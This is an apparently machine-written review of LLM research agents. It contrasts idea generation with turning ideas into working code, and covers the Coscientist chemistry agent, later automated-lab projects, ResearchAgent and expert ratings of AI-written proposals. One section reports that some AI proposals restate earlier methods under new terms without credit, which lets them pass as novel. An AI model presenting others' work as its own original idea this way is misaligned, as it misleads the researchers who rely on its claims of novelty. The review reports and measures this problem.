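# LLM agents for scientific research: generating ideas versus turning them into working code

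## The two halves of research: forming an idea and developing it

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large amount of text to continue any text it is given. Since about 2023, researchers have built systems around LLMs to do parts of scientific work. Some propose research ideas, others write the code and run the experiments that test an idea, and a few attempt a whole project, including the paper. Proposing and testing ideas require different resources, and a system can be good at one and poor at the other. Anyone who wants to automate research therefore needs to know which of the two limits progress.

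### What an LLM agent is

Nearly all of these systems are agents. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an LLM agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is any program the model can call, such as a web search, a file editor or a Python interpreter. The model produces only text. A second program, called the scaffold or harness, reads that text, runs the requested tools and adds the results to the model's next input.

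*On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) describes a single turn of the loop. The model receives the user's request, the latest outcome and a summary of earlier turns. It writes some reasoning and then, usually, a snippet of code that uses a tool. The harness runs the snippet and appends its output. The loop ends when the model writes an answer without code, which goes to the user.

The loop helps more with writing code than with forming ideas, because failed code produces an error message that the model can read and use to try again, while a weak idea produces none. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey of the field through June 2026. They write that the value of an idea is hard to see when it is proposed, because it depends on experiments that nobody has run yet.

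### The steps, and where the line falls

In a small machine learning project, a researcher reads earlier papers, picks a problem, thinks of a method that might solve it and writes a plan for testing the method. Someone then writes the code, runs it, finds out why it fails, fixes it, runs it again and interprets the results.

Idea formulation covers the work up to and including the plan, and produces a written description of a problem, a proposed method and a way to test it. Development then involves turning the idea into working code, running it and getting trustworthy results. Some systems start with development. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) includes an overview of research systems, which describes Agent Laboratory as taking its idea from a person and doing the rest itself.

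Much of development is repairing code, and even a tiny error unrelated to the scientific idea can prevent a result. *Collaborative Evolving Strategy for Automatic Data-Centric Development* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from an agent built on GPT-4. The agent's code tried to get the date from a table with several labels on each row as if each row had only one. Python stopped with an error that named the problem, but the agent used the faulty line anyway. The version that worked selected the date label by name.

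Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *AIM*, put the division into symbols. An idea *x* is a piece of text with a title, a short hypothesis and experiment plans. An implementation process *g* turns it into a runnable program *g(x)*, and a fixed test *v* gives that program a score. The value of the idea is then

*f(x) = v(g(x))*.

The quality of an idea *x* can only be measured indirectly, by scoring a program. If the program does not match the idea, the score measures a different idea. Choi and colleagues attribute most of the effort to *g* and *v*, since writing down another *x* takes little. They also assume that each idea leads to one fixed program, which simplifies the mathematics but is rarely true.

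Papers differ on whether the experiment plan belongs to the idea or to its development. Choi and colleagues count it as part of the idea. So does *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey that puts planning in the same stage as forming hypotheses. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, put it in the same category as the code. The system in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) makes planning a separate step, with one agent that generates ideas and another that turns each idea into testable claims with datasets, baselines and metrics. All of these choices are defensible, because a plan includes both broad decisions and details. Deciding to test an idea on arithmetic problems against the usual method is part of thinking it through, but which problems to use, and how many, often stays open until someone starts to code.

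Developing an idea can also change it. Li and Chen reconstructed the history of eight research projects using the researchers' notes and papers, and in each one a particular result or paper had changed the idea. One project studied how a model could learn to describe tables in sentences from only a few hundred examples. The researchers began with an existing type of network that can either generate a word or copy one from the table. After a first experiment, they concluded that copying is much easier to learn from so few examples than fluent language. They kept the copying half and replaced the language half with a model already trained to produce fluent language, and this replacement became the project's idea.

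### One idea and the choices it leaves open

Here is a machine-learning idea in one sentence: give a language model more high-quality text near the end of its training, and it will score higher on tests. It is a sensible idea, and developers of language models often do something like it. But no computer can run the sentence. Before any number appears, somebody has to settle at least the following:

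- **Dataset:** which text counts as high-quality, how large a share it gets, and when "near the end" begins.
- **Baseline:** what the new model has to beat. The obvious choice is the same model without the extra good text, trained on the same total amount.
- **Settings:** the size of the model, and the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's internal numbers. The rate normally falls during training, and somebody has to choose the schedule.
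- **Metric:** the error in predicting unseen text, or the score on some set of benchmarks, and then which benchmarks and how to average them.
- **Failures:** whether to repeat a run that crashes, leave it out or count it as zero.

The learning-rate schedule may affect whether curated text helps, though it looks like the dullest item on the list. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), which documents the training of a small language model, contains almost exactly this experiment. It compares runs with and without a higher proportion of curated text in the last 10% of training, under two schedules. When the rate stayed constant for most of the run and dropped in the last tenth, the model with more curated text had the best score of the four configurations, 38.10. When the rate fell along a smooth cosine curve, the model with more curated text scored slightly below the model without it. The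 report offers only a conjecture about the cause of this second result, which is that by the end of the cosine curve the rate may be too low for the model to adapt to the new mix.

*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) compared models trained with the same high-quality data placed in a different tenth of the run. The best position depended on the learning-rate schedule and other training settings, and under some schedules it may come well before the end. So two people could correctly code the same one-sentence idea about where to place the data and report opposite results because their training settings differed.

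Either half could arguably be blamed for that. The person who formed the idea could have named the schedule, and the person who coded it could have tried both. *IdeaAMBIG* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for such cases. A written method is not ready for coding if two competent implementers could make materially different choices about its core, with no evidence of which one the author intended. Routine settings may be left unspecified. The test is useful, but someone has to know in advance which settings are routine, and most people would have counted the learning-rate schedule as routine.

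Full proposals leave gaps too. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, had 43 researchers carry out ideas that other people or an LLM had written. The researchers could change experimental details but not the method. They made about three kinds of change per project, most often to the dataset, then to the model under test and the wording of prompts. One AI-written proposal called for a dataset that does not exist. Another idea was so vague that its researcher had to invent the method, and Si and colleagues dropped it from the study. Some researchers added a stronger baseline or a newer model, so not every change filled a gap.

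Ma and colleagues went back to the 24 AI-written proposals from that study and found a gap in the core method of seven. To test what happens when nobody notices such a gap, they removed one essential detail from a complete description in twenty cases and had GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, write the code. Fourteen of the twenty programs ran, but only six did what the original method required, so a program that runs may still test the wrong thing. With the missing detail supplied, nineteen ran and eighteen were faithful to the method. Because the gaps were made on purpose, these rates are weak evidence of how often ordinary ideas go wrong.

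Identifying a missing decision seems to be harder than dealing with it. Ma and colleagues tested the same model on 163 real gaps, most of them from questions that programmers had posted about published code. The model identified the missing decision 40.5% of the time under the easier of two conditions. When told what was missing, it requested sufficient information about 80% of the time.

A more detailed plan leaves fewer choices to development, but it still leaves some. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave LLM agents a dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate. The agents decided how to clean the data, which other variables to account for and which statistical model to use, all of which are part of development. Over nearly 5,000 runs on three datasets, they often disagreed about whether the data supported the hypothesis. On a question about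 television news and political views, the estimates ranged from negative to positive, even among runs that had passed an AI auditor's check. Part of the spread was deliberate, because the agents were supposed to look for supporting results under two of the five sets of instructions. But agents with neutral instructions had the same freedom over the analysis.

### Where the comparison comes from

In the related-work section of a July 2024 paper, Yang and colleagues, a team centred on Microsoft Research Asia, divide scientific research into forming a new idea and developing it. On the potential of LLMs in research, they cite case studies by Daniil Boiko, Robert MacKnight and Gabe Gomes, who made the chemistry agent now known as Coscientist. For a more systematic approach to forming ideas, they cite ResearchAgent, which drafts proposals from the scientific literature. They write that development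 "has not been well studied yet", especially data-centric development.

The authors were presenting their own development agent, Co-STEER, and had a reason to use the related-work section to show that their work was new. They give no count of papers. They also define "development" narrowly, putting agents that build machine-learning models and assistants that write software in separate paragraphs, though both involve writing and running code. The chemistry agent doesn't clearly belong with systems that generate ideas, since Kong and colleagues and *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* both list it among systems that carry out experiments. The claim may well have been right in 2024, but it needs more support than its paragraph provides.

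"Data-centric" work improves the data and leaves the model's design alone. It produces data, such as a new feature, which is a quantity computed from raw records for a model to use. Yang and colleagues take their example from finance, where a factor is a formula that turns market or company data into one number per stock per day. A simple factor is the percentage change in a share's price over the past month. Researchers publish factors in words and formulas, and a developer has to find the right data, write the code and check the values. This task is convenient for testing agents because an expert can write a correct version, called the ground truth, and compare its values with the agent's. The idea about high-quality text is data-centric in a looser sense, since it changes the model's input but not its design.

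### What different kinds of evidence can show

When a research project fails, the failure alone does not show whether the problem was the idea or its development. The idea may have been wrong, or right only under conditions that nobody wrote down, or the code may have tested something else. It is therefore important to ask whether a study's results are evidence about ideas, development, or both.

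Case reports describe what one system did on tasks its makers chose. They often cover both halves of research, and they can show that something is possible but not how often it happens. Expert ratings of written proposals measure only how good the ideas look on paper, because nobody has developed them. A randomised trial can go further by having human researchers carry out the proposals, which tests the ideas without involving agents in development. Counts of published papers show where researchers have spent their effort, which may not be where the difficulty lies.

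Most benchmarks of research code test development, because they give an agent somebody else's task or method and score what its code does. When agents run whole projects, they do both halves, so it is hard to trace a weakness in the final paper to either one. Experiments that send every idea to the same coding agent separate the two better, because differences in the results then come mainly from the ideas, at least as far as that agent can carry them out. Laboratories also publish records of how their own staff use agents. These records cover real work, but the laboratory chooses which to publish and often sells the agent.

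## Case reports: a chemistry agent that planned and ran its own experiments

The case studies that Yang and colleagues cited in 2024 concern a chemistry agent from Carnegie Mellon University. Gabe Gomes, a chemist there, built it with two doctoral students, Daniil Boiko and Robert MacKnight. It runs on GPT-4, which OpenAI released four weeks before the preprint of 11 April 2023. That preprint, *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes, 2023), reported three tasks and called the system only "the Agent". *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023), published in *Nature* that December, names the system Coscientist and covers six tasks. It added one author, Ben Kline of Emerald Cloud Lab, a company whose remotely operated laboratory the agent used in some of the tests.

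Robots ran chemistry experiments before today's LLMs existed. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a mobile robot that ran photocatalysis experiments for many days in 2020 with almost no human help. With Coscientist, a chemist could instead ask for a reaction in plain English, and the agent would work out a procedure and write the robot's code.

### How the agent works

Coscientist runs the usual agent loop, in which a copy of GPT-4, the Planner, chooses among four commands at each turn.

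The GOOGLE command passes a question to a second language model, which turns it into search queries, opens web pages and returns an answer. PYTHON runs calculations inside a container, a sealed-off part of the computer where faulty code can do little harm. DOCUMENTATION searches the manuals of laboratory equipment. EXPERIMENT sends finished code to the equipment or gives a person a procedure to follow by hand.

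The manual search mattered because the laboratory's robot had a heater-shaker module released after GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, so the model could not have memorised the module's commands. The robot, an OT-2, moves small volumes of liquid between the wells of plastic plates. The team used another OpenAI model to convert each section of the OT-2 manual into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. When the Planner sends a query about a piece of equipment, the program converts the query in the same way, finds the sections with the closest numbers and gives their text to the Planner.

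### From the prompt to the product

The most complex test was to carry out two well-known reactions, the Suzuki and Sonogashira couplings, which use a palladium catalyst to join two carbon atoms. Both reactions use an aryl halide, a ring-shaped molecule carrying an atom such as bromine or iodine. The Suzuki reaction combines it with a boronic acid, while the Sonogashira reaction combines it with an alkyne, a molecule with a triple bond between two carbon atoms. A plan that mixes up these reactants fails even if the code is well written.

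The researchers filled a plate with four aryl halides, one alkyne, one boronic acid, two palladium catalysts, two bases and a solvent. Their prompt told the agent where each reagent was, according to Chemistry World, a magazine that covered the *Nature* paper. The agent then searched the web for the reactions and their usual conditions, and about half of its searches led to Wikipedia. It matched the coupling partners correctly. In the run described in the preprint, it picked bromobenzene for the Suzuki reaction and iodobenzene for the Sonogashira reaction, then calculated the volumes and wrote a Python program for the robot. The design took less than four minutes, according to *Meet 'Coscientist,' your AI lab partner*, Stoughton's article for the US National Science Foundation, which supported the work.

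The program used the wrong name for one of the heater-shaker's commands. Without a hint from the researchers, the agent searched the manual, corrected the name and produced a version that ran. In a second example from the preprint, the agent tried to do a calculation with SymPy, a Python package for algebra, which was not installed on the computer. After the error message, it rewrote the code in basic Python. The new code ran but displayed nothing because the agent had left out the instruction to print the answer, so it added one. Boiko and colleagues considered this ability to correct code the most remarkable reasoning the agent showed.

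Boiko analysed the finished samples by gas chromatography–mass spectrometry, which separates the compounds in a mixture by how long each takes to pass through a column, then breaks them up and weighs the fragments. In the Suzuki sample, a compound came out at 9.53 minutes with the same fragment pattern as pure biphenyl, the expected product. In the Sonogashira sample, a compound at 12.92 minutes had the right molecular weight and fragments very close to those of the reference compound. Such a match identifies the product but does not show how much formed.

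### The six tasks

The couplings were part of one of the six tasks in the *Nature* paper:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Plan syntheses of seven known compounds | GPT-4 with web search got the top score in every trial for four compounds. No other model passed on ibuprofen, but some did better on ethyl acetate and benzoic acid. |
| Search equipment documentation | The agent found the right functions in the cloud laboratory's guide for every request. |
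| Run a command in the cloud laboratory | The agent's code ran a chromatography test on a caffeine sample, but an air bubble went in with the sample. |
| Control the pipetting robot | The robot coloured alternate rows of a plate and drew a cross, a rectangle and a diagonal. |
| Combine several instruments and sources of data | The agent worked out which wells held red, yellow and blue liquid, after a hint. It also carried out the two couplings. |
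| Optimise reactions using existing data | With at most 20 choices per game, GPT-4 found better conditions than a standard optimisation algorithm. |

People graded the synthesis plans on a scale from 1 to 5. A plan scored 5 if it was chemically accurate and very detailed, 4 if it lacked only the quantities, and 3 if the chemistry was right but there was no step-by-step procedure. Anything lower counted as a failure. Boiko and colleagues call the grading "inherently subjective" and warn that another grader might give different scores. Among correct plans, the scale mostly measures detail. Nobody made the compounds to test the plans.

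The optimisation task has firmer numbers. The team took two published datasets in which chemists had already measured the yield of every combination of conditions, such as solvent, base and ligand (a molecule that attaches to the metal catalyst). The agent chose a combination, received its yield from the table and chose again. If *y* is the yield of one choice, *ȳ* the average over the whole dataset and *y*<sub>max</sub> the best yield in it, the score for that choice is

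*(y − ȳ) / (y*<sub>max</sub>* − ȳ)*.

A score of 1 means the best possible conditions, and 0 is the average for random picks. If the average yield were 40% and the best 90%, a choice yielding 65% would score 0.5. GPT-4's scores rose as it collected results, and on the Suzuki data its best result so far beat that of Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method that also uses earlier results to pick the next trial. GPT-4 may have seen these datasets in training, but the team thinks this is unlikely to explain the result because some of the model's first guesses were poor.

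### What the agent decided and what people supplied

Boiko and colleagues write that "no human decision-making was involved" in the couplings, although a person moved the plates. That is a fair description of the run itself, in which the agent chose the reagents and amounts, wrote the program and repaired it. But people had already chosen the two reactions, the robot and the contents of the plate. Once the agent had the right partner for a reaction, it had only sixteen combinations of reagents to choose from, made up of four aryl halides, two catalysts and two bases.

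The experiment did not need a new hypothesis, because chemists have known both reactions since the 1970s. The agent planned how to carry out the reactions, which is part of forming an idea, but the prompt supplied the problem and the basic method. Most of its work was development. It turned a request into code, got the code to run and obtained a product. *CMU-Designed Artificially Intelligent Coscientist Automates Scientific Discovery* (Duffy, 2023), the university's announcement, quotes Gomes describing the benefit in those terms. He says that the ability to code is one of the main barriers to using automated laboratories.

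The agent came closest to an open research question in the preprint, when it was asked to develop a new anticancer drug. It looked up current trends in the field, selected a biological target, requested a molecular structure that might act on it and planned a synthesis. Nobody made the compound, so the exercise does not show that the idea was good. Alán Aspuru-Guzik, a chemist at the University of Toronto, told Chemistry World that Coscientist had not yet produced a published discovery.

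### Whether the capabilities were "emergent"

The preprint's title uses the word "emergent", which has a technical meaning. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defines emergent abilities as those that larger models have and smaller models lack, so they can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. To show emergence in this sense, Boiko and colleagues would have had to run the same tasks on models of increasing size. They did compare GPT-4 with the older GPT-3.5 on some tasks, but GPT-3.5 did worse mainly because it failed to put its answers in the required format.

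The *Nature* paper dropped "emergent" from its title and made a looser claim, that the capabilities "emerge when LLMs gain access to relevant research tools". The ibuprofen result supports this a little, since only GPT-4 with web search produced an acceptable plan. But the claim is also partly true by definition, because a language model cannot move liquid without being connected to a robot.

Researchers also use "emergent" for abilities that nobody specifically trained a model to have. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that such claims assume the ability is new and does not rely on memorised training data. The model is unlikely to have memorised the heater-shaker repair, because the module was newer than the training data. But the repair is weaker evidence of a new ability. Reading a manual and fixing a line of code is ordinary work for a model that can program, so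 "combined" would have been a more accurate word than "emergent".

### Later agents and measured improvements

In Coscientist's coupling reactions, feedback helped the agent repair its code, but the chemical result did not lead to another experiment. In several agents now, a measured result determines what the laboratory does next, and the survey *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) treats this difference as important.

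OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes how a new hypothesis led to an improvement in Chan–Lam coupling, a reaction that medicinal chemists use to join carbon to nitrogen. GPT-5.4 worked with Maria, an AI system and automated laboratory from the company Molecule.one. GPT-5.4 generated and ranked thousands of proposals for improving several kinds of reaction, and chemists read the highest-ranked ones and chose four to test. One proposal, which surprised the chemists, was to add a mild oxidant such as TEMPO when coupling primary sulfonamides, a group of compounds that usually gives low yields.

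Maria turned the proposal into laboratory instructions and ran 10,080 small reactions in two rounds, the second designed around the results of the first. The average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%, and the share of reactions yielding more than 30% rose from 15.6% to 37.5%. Chemists then repeated 14 of the pairings by hand at a larger scale and got higher yields in 11. They had also corrected the experimental plan, most importantly by ruling out a solvent that might have reacted with some of the oxidants. The agent supplied the hypothesis and did much of the development, while people filtered the ideas and checked the work. Of the four proposals the chemists selected, three held up in Maria's laboratory and one failed, but this is weak evidence about the quality of the thousands they left out.

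A February 2026 project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks was closer to pure optimisation. GPT-5 designed experiments to make a protein more cheaply outside living cells, and Ginkgo's automated laboratory ran them. The project ran 36,000 experiments over six months, according to the trade publication R&D World. SynBioBeta, a biotechnology news site, reported that the cost of the reaction's ingredients fell to $422 per gram of protein, from the previous record of $698. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, the project's paper, also reports a 27% increase in protein per litre.

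These demonstrations are becoming faster. The project on Chan–Lam coupling took three months. According to Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery*, Maria and Google's Gemini 4 took 31 days to conceive and validate a new process for making drug-like molecules in a single vessel, which the company announced in November 2026.

### From one success to a success rate

One good run is enough to show that an LLM agent can design a coupling reaction and get a robot to perform it. A laboratory run is also better evidence than an exam. The review *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which models that answered questions about a field well were not reliably competent in the laboratory. A chemical product is also easier to check than the output of agents that write whole machine-learning papers, because a chemist can test it with a spectrometer.

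However, the spectrometer data cannot show whether the agent's reasons were correct. In different runs, Coscientist justified choosing one aryl halide by its high reactivity and another by its lower toxicity, and the products would look the same even if both explanations were wrong. *Autonomous Research Agents* warns of this gap between results and explanations. OpenAI likewise has good measurements of TEMPO's effect but still needs to investigate why it works.

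Reliability is harder to judge, because that requires counting all the attempts, including the failures. The *Nature* paper involved only a handful of physical reactions, and Aspuru-Guzik wanted evidence that the system was "very robust". Small omissions can also make a case look better than it was. In the colour test, the agent needed a hint to think about how different colours absorb light. The *Nature* paper mentions this hint, but the main text of the preprint does not. *LabApprentice* (2026), a paper on laboratory robots, cites a full count from another automated chemistry laboratory, in which experts judged only 24.9% of 607 agent-generated protocols to be executable. That figure does not apply to Coscientist, which had different equipment and tasks, but it shows how many failures a few successful examples can leave out.

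Other chemists could not easily collect such a count for Coscientist, because Boiko and colleagues feared misuse and withheld the full code, data and prompts. The journal's reviewers could try the system through a web application, but everyone else got a simpler version that may give different results. Published cases also cannot show how often agents succeed across laboratories, since a team whose agent never produced anything has little to publish.

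A case report also needs a comparison to show that an agent is better than the alternative. The university claimed in its announcement that a person working with Coscientist can design and run an experiment faster and more accurately than a person alone, but none of the six tasks tested this. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Aspuru-Guzik, 2026) did include comparisons for an agent that screened oxidants for making a dye. In a simulation that replayed stored measurements, the agent reached the best condition at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order, which is a weak baseline. On the real instrument, the agent ranked the oxidants in the same order as a conventional analysis script, so the script would have done that part of the work just as well.

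## Expert ratings of ideas that nobody has yet tested

No instrument measures the quality of a research idea, so teams that build idea-generating systems have mostly asked experts or other language models to score the proposals. Scoring ideas takes much less work than carrying them out. It also avoids one weakness of case reports, because raters can score a whole batch of proposals, including the bad ones, and compare it with a batch that people wrote.

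ResearchAgent is an early example. The Microsoft Research Asia team cited the system in 2024 for its more systematic approach to forming ideas. *ResearchAgent* (Baek, Jauhar and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works and how ten researchers rated its output. The paper came out in April 2024 and appeared at NAACL, a conference on language technology, in 2025.

### How ResearchAgent builds a proposal

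ResearchAgent starts from one published paper, the core paper. It collects papers that the core paper cites or that cite it, and keeps those with abstracts most similar to the core paper's. GPT-4 then reads the titles and abstracts.

Papers found through citations tend to stay within one field. To bring in concepts from further away, Baek and colleagues built a store of concepts from 50,091 papers. A program picked out the named concepts in each title and abstract, such as "database", and counted how often each pair occurred in the same paper. For a new core paper, the system looks for concepts that are missing from the collected papers but often occur alongside the concepts in them. If *c*<sub>1</sub> to *c*<sub>n</sub> are the concepts in the collected papers, the score of a candidate concept *e* is

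*score(e) = P(e) × P(c*<sub>1</sub>* | e) × P(c*<sub>2</sub>* | e) × … × P(c*<sub>n</sub>* | e)*.

Here *P(e)* is how common the candidate is, and *P(c | e)* is how often *c* appears where *e* does. The formula applies Bayes' rule and makes the simplifying assumption that concepts occur independently of one another. The system keeps the candidates with the highest scores.

Suppose the collected papers mention two concepts, A and B. Candidate X appears in 2% of all papers, and of those papers, 50% mention A and 10% mention B, so X scores 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.001. Candidate Y appears in 10% of all papers, and of those, 5% mention A and 5% mention B, so Y scores 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00025. The system ranks X above Y, although X is rarer. In one real case, the store supplied the gene-editing technique CRISPR and a reference panel of fruit-fly genetics, and GPT-4 proposed a study connecting genetic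 variability with uses of CRISPR.

GPT-4 writes the proposal in three steps. It first writes a research problem *p* from the literature *L*, then a method *m* from the problem and the literature, and then an experiment design *d* from all of these:

*p = f(L)*, *m = f(p, L)*, *d = f(p, m, L)*.

All three steps belong to idea formulation, and ResearchAgent writes no code.

Fifteen reviewing agents, also prompts to a language model, then criticise the proposal. Five review the problem, five the method and five the experiment design, each on a single criterion such as originality, rigour or feasibility. To fit the criteria to human judgement, researchers scored ten ideas on each criterion from 1 to 5, and the model used these examples to write a detailed description of the criterion. This brought the spread of GPT-4's scores closer to the spread of human scores. ResearchAgent revises the proposal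 in response to the reviews, and the proposal's scores stopped rising after about three rounds.

### Which parts of the system helped

Baek and colleagues ran the system on 300 core papers, each with more than 20 citations, and compared it with a version without the concept store and a version given only the core paper. GPT-4 graded the results, and ten researchers in computer science, medicine and biology rated 150 ideas generated from their own papers. Both the researchers and GPT-4 rated the full system highest on every criterion.

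The related papers mattered more than the concept store. GPT-4's average score for research problems, on a five-point scale, was 4.52 with the full system, 4.35 without the concepts, 4.26 without the related papers and 4.20 without either. For experiment designs, removing the concepts lowered the score from 4.18 to 4.02, but replacing them with random ones lowered it only to 4.13. Much of the small gain from the concepts therefore seems to have come from giving GPT-4 extra material of any kind rather than from the retrieval formula.

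In this evaluation, GPT-4 both wrote the ideas and graded them, using the same criteria that the reviewing agents had used to improve them. The human ratings make the result more credible, but the researchers compared only versions of ResearchAgent. They included no human-written ideas, so the study could not show whether the system's proposals were as good as a researcher's.

### A blind comparison with researchers' ideas

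Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, were the first to make that comparison on a large scale. They recruited specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Forty-nine wrote one idea each and 79 reviewed ideas; 24 did both. The writers had ten days and spent 5.5 hours on average. They were paid $300 each, with a $1,000 bonus for the five best ideas. All the ideas were for new ways of prompting language models, on seven topics such as reducing bias or factual errors.

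The AI ideas came from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024. For each topic, the agent retrieved up to 120 papers and ranked them. It then wrote 4,000 short "seed" ideas, with ten of the top-ranked papers in each prompt. A second program discarded ideas too similar in meaning to an earlier one, which left about 200.

The agent expanded the surviving ideas into full proposals and ranked them in a tournament. In each of five rounds, Claude compared pairs of proposals with similar numbers of wins, and the one it judged better gained a point. Si and colleagues had tested this ranking method on submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, Claude identified the accepted one 71.4% of the time.

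For every human idea, the study included an AI idea on the same topic. A language model rewrote all the proposals in one style, and experts in a small test could not then tell the AI ideas from the human ones. The first author also picked a third group of 49 ideas by hand from the agent's output. Only 17 of them were also among the agent's own top choices.

The reviewers wrote 298 reviews, with these average scores out of 10:

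| Criterion | Human ideas | AI ideas, ranked by the agent | AI ideas, picked by a researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The AI ideas scored higher on novelty, and the difference was statistically significant whether the team treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The human ideas scored slightly higher on feasibility, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

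These scores are outdated, since they describe a 2024 model, and they cover only one narrow kind of research. The comparison also did not use the researchers' best ideas. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea during the study, and the writers on average ranked their ideas at about the top 43% of their own past ideas. The AI ideas, by contrast, were the highest ranked from a pool of thousands.

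The reviewers also agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance. Si and colleagues repeatedly split the reviewers into two halves, used one half's scores to find the top and bottom quarter of ideas, and checked whether the other half agreed on which ideas were better. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. By the same measure, reviewers of finished papers agreed 66.0% of the time at NeurIPS 2021 and 71.9% at ICLR 2024. Averages over a hundred reviews can still reveal a difference between two groups of ideas, but a single idea's score is weak evidence of its quality.

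The reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their scores for excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but barely with those for feasibility (0.10), meaning how easily someone could develop the idea. A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

### Ideas that only look new

A reviewer can recognise an old idea only if they already know the earlier paper or find it. In the 2024 study, 80 of the 298 reviews linked to existing papers to argue that a method was not new, but the reviewers were not told to search for copying.

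In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to examine 50 AI-written documents, assume that each one copied something, and look for the source. Thirty-six were new proposals from a slightly cheaper run of the 2024 agent, four were examples that Si and colleagues had published, and ten were papers by The AI Scientist, a system that automates whole research projects. A score of 5 meant that the method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, and a 4 meant that much of it combined two or three earlier works without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then emailed the researchers who wrote the supposed sources to check these scores.

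The authors confirmed 12 of the 50 cases, or 24%. The total was 18, or 36%, including claims left unconfirmed because the authors did not reply. The experts considered only two documents completely original.

One of the confirmed cases was a published example from the 2024 study, a proposal called "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification". Its method matched that of a 2023 paper on measuring how confident a language model is, but it used new terms. For instance, it called the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph". The study's reviewers had not noticed the match.

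The instruction to assume copying may have made the experts too suspicious, and in four cases the source's authors lowered the score by two points or more. The experts also did not look for sources of human-written proposals, so the study cannot show that AI copies more than people do. A match does not prove that the model copied, since it could have reinvented the method. Either way, the idea is not new, which makes the high novelty scores of 2024 less convincing.

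The agent's own check for such overlaps removed only about 1% of proposals. To find out why such checks fail, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were given the source paper, both recognised the match about 89% of the time. When they first had to find the paper through an academic search engine, the rates fell to 51.3% for Claude and 68.5% for GPT-4o, so more of the failures came from the search than from recognising the match.

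Newer checks do better. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) introduces ClaimNov, which compares individual claims instead of whole proposals. In a test with 380 disguised versions of 95 published papers, it caught 97% of them and rejected only 1.5% of ideas that researchers later pursued. But the original papers were always in the search pool, which makes the task easier than finding an obscure source in the whole literature.

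### How AI ideas differ from published ones

Ideas that look new individually can still be very similar as a group, as the duplicates among the 4,000 seed ideas showed. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) studied this in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, using 11,683 papers from three machine-learning conferences and the journal *Nature Communications*. For each paper, they identified four to eight earlier works that probably led to its idea. Nine language models each read the titles and abstracts of those works and proposed an idea. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, then labelled every idea by its motive and its type of method, with seven categories for each. Its labels agreed well with those of two of the researchers.

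The language models proposed connecting existing work more often than the published papers did. Bridging separate literatures or methods was the main motive for 47.1% to 64.2% of each model's ideas, across nine models, compared with 12.1% of the published ideas. Combining existing approaches was the main method in 22.5% to 38.7% of each model's ideas and 5.1% of the published ones. ResearchAgent's CRISPR proposal is an idea of this type, and the system's concept store is meant to encourage such connections.

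To measure the whole difference, Chen and colleagues used the total variation distance,

*TVD = ½ × Σ |P(c) − Q(c)|*,

where *P(c)* and *Q(c)* are the shares of the models' and the published ideas in category *c*. It gives the share of ideas that would need a different label for the two distributions to match. For motives, the closest model was Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 0.348, so more than a third of its ideas would need a different motive.

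The prompt may have encouraged this pattern, because it gave the model several papers and asked for gaps across them. But the tendency toward bridging persisted under other prompts, and giving two of the models summaries of the full papers did not reduce it. Turning on a reasoning mode, in which the model works through the problem before answering, increased it. In one small model, Qwen3-8B, the share of bridging motives rose from 49.7% to 71.1%.

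A deeper problem with the comparison is that published ideas have already been developed. Chen and colleagues found that 9.1% of published ideas replace one part of an existing method, compared with 0.9% of the ideas from two of the models. The table-description project that Li and Chen reconstructed ended with such a replacement, but the researchers arrived at it only after a first experiment. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how far the ideas had been developed rather than whether a person or a model produced them.

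In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) also compared AI proposals with published human papers, but with later ones than the models drew on. Six language models wrote more than 90,000 proposals from the literature up to the end of 2025, and the team compared these with papers from January to August 2026 in four areas of computer science. On a measure that gives more weight to rare similarities, the human papers matched each other on only 11% to 14% of their main points, and the AI proposals matched the papers at 18% of that level on average. The proposals matched the papers far more often on problems and motives than on concrete approaches and research plans.

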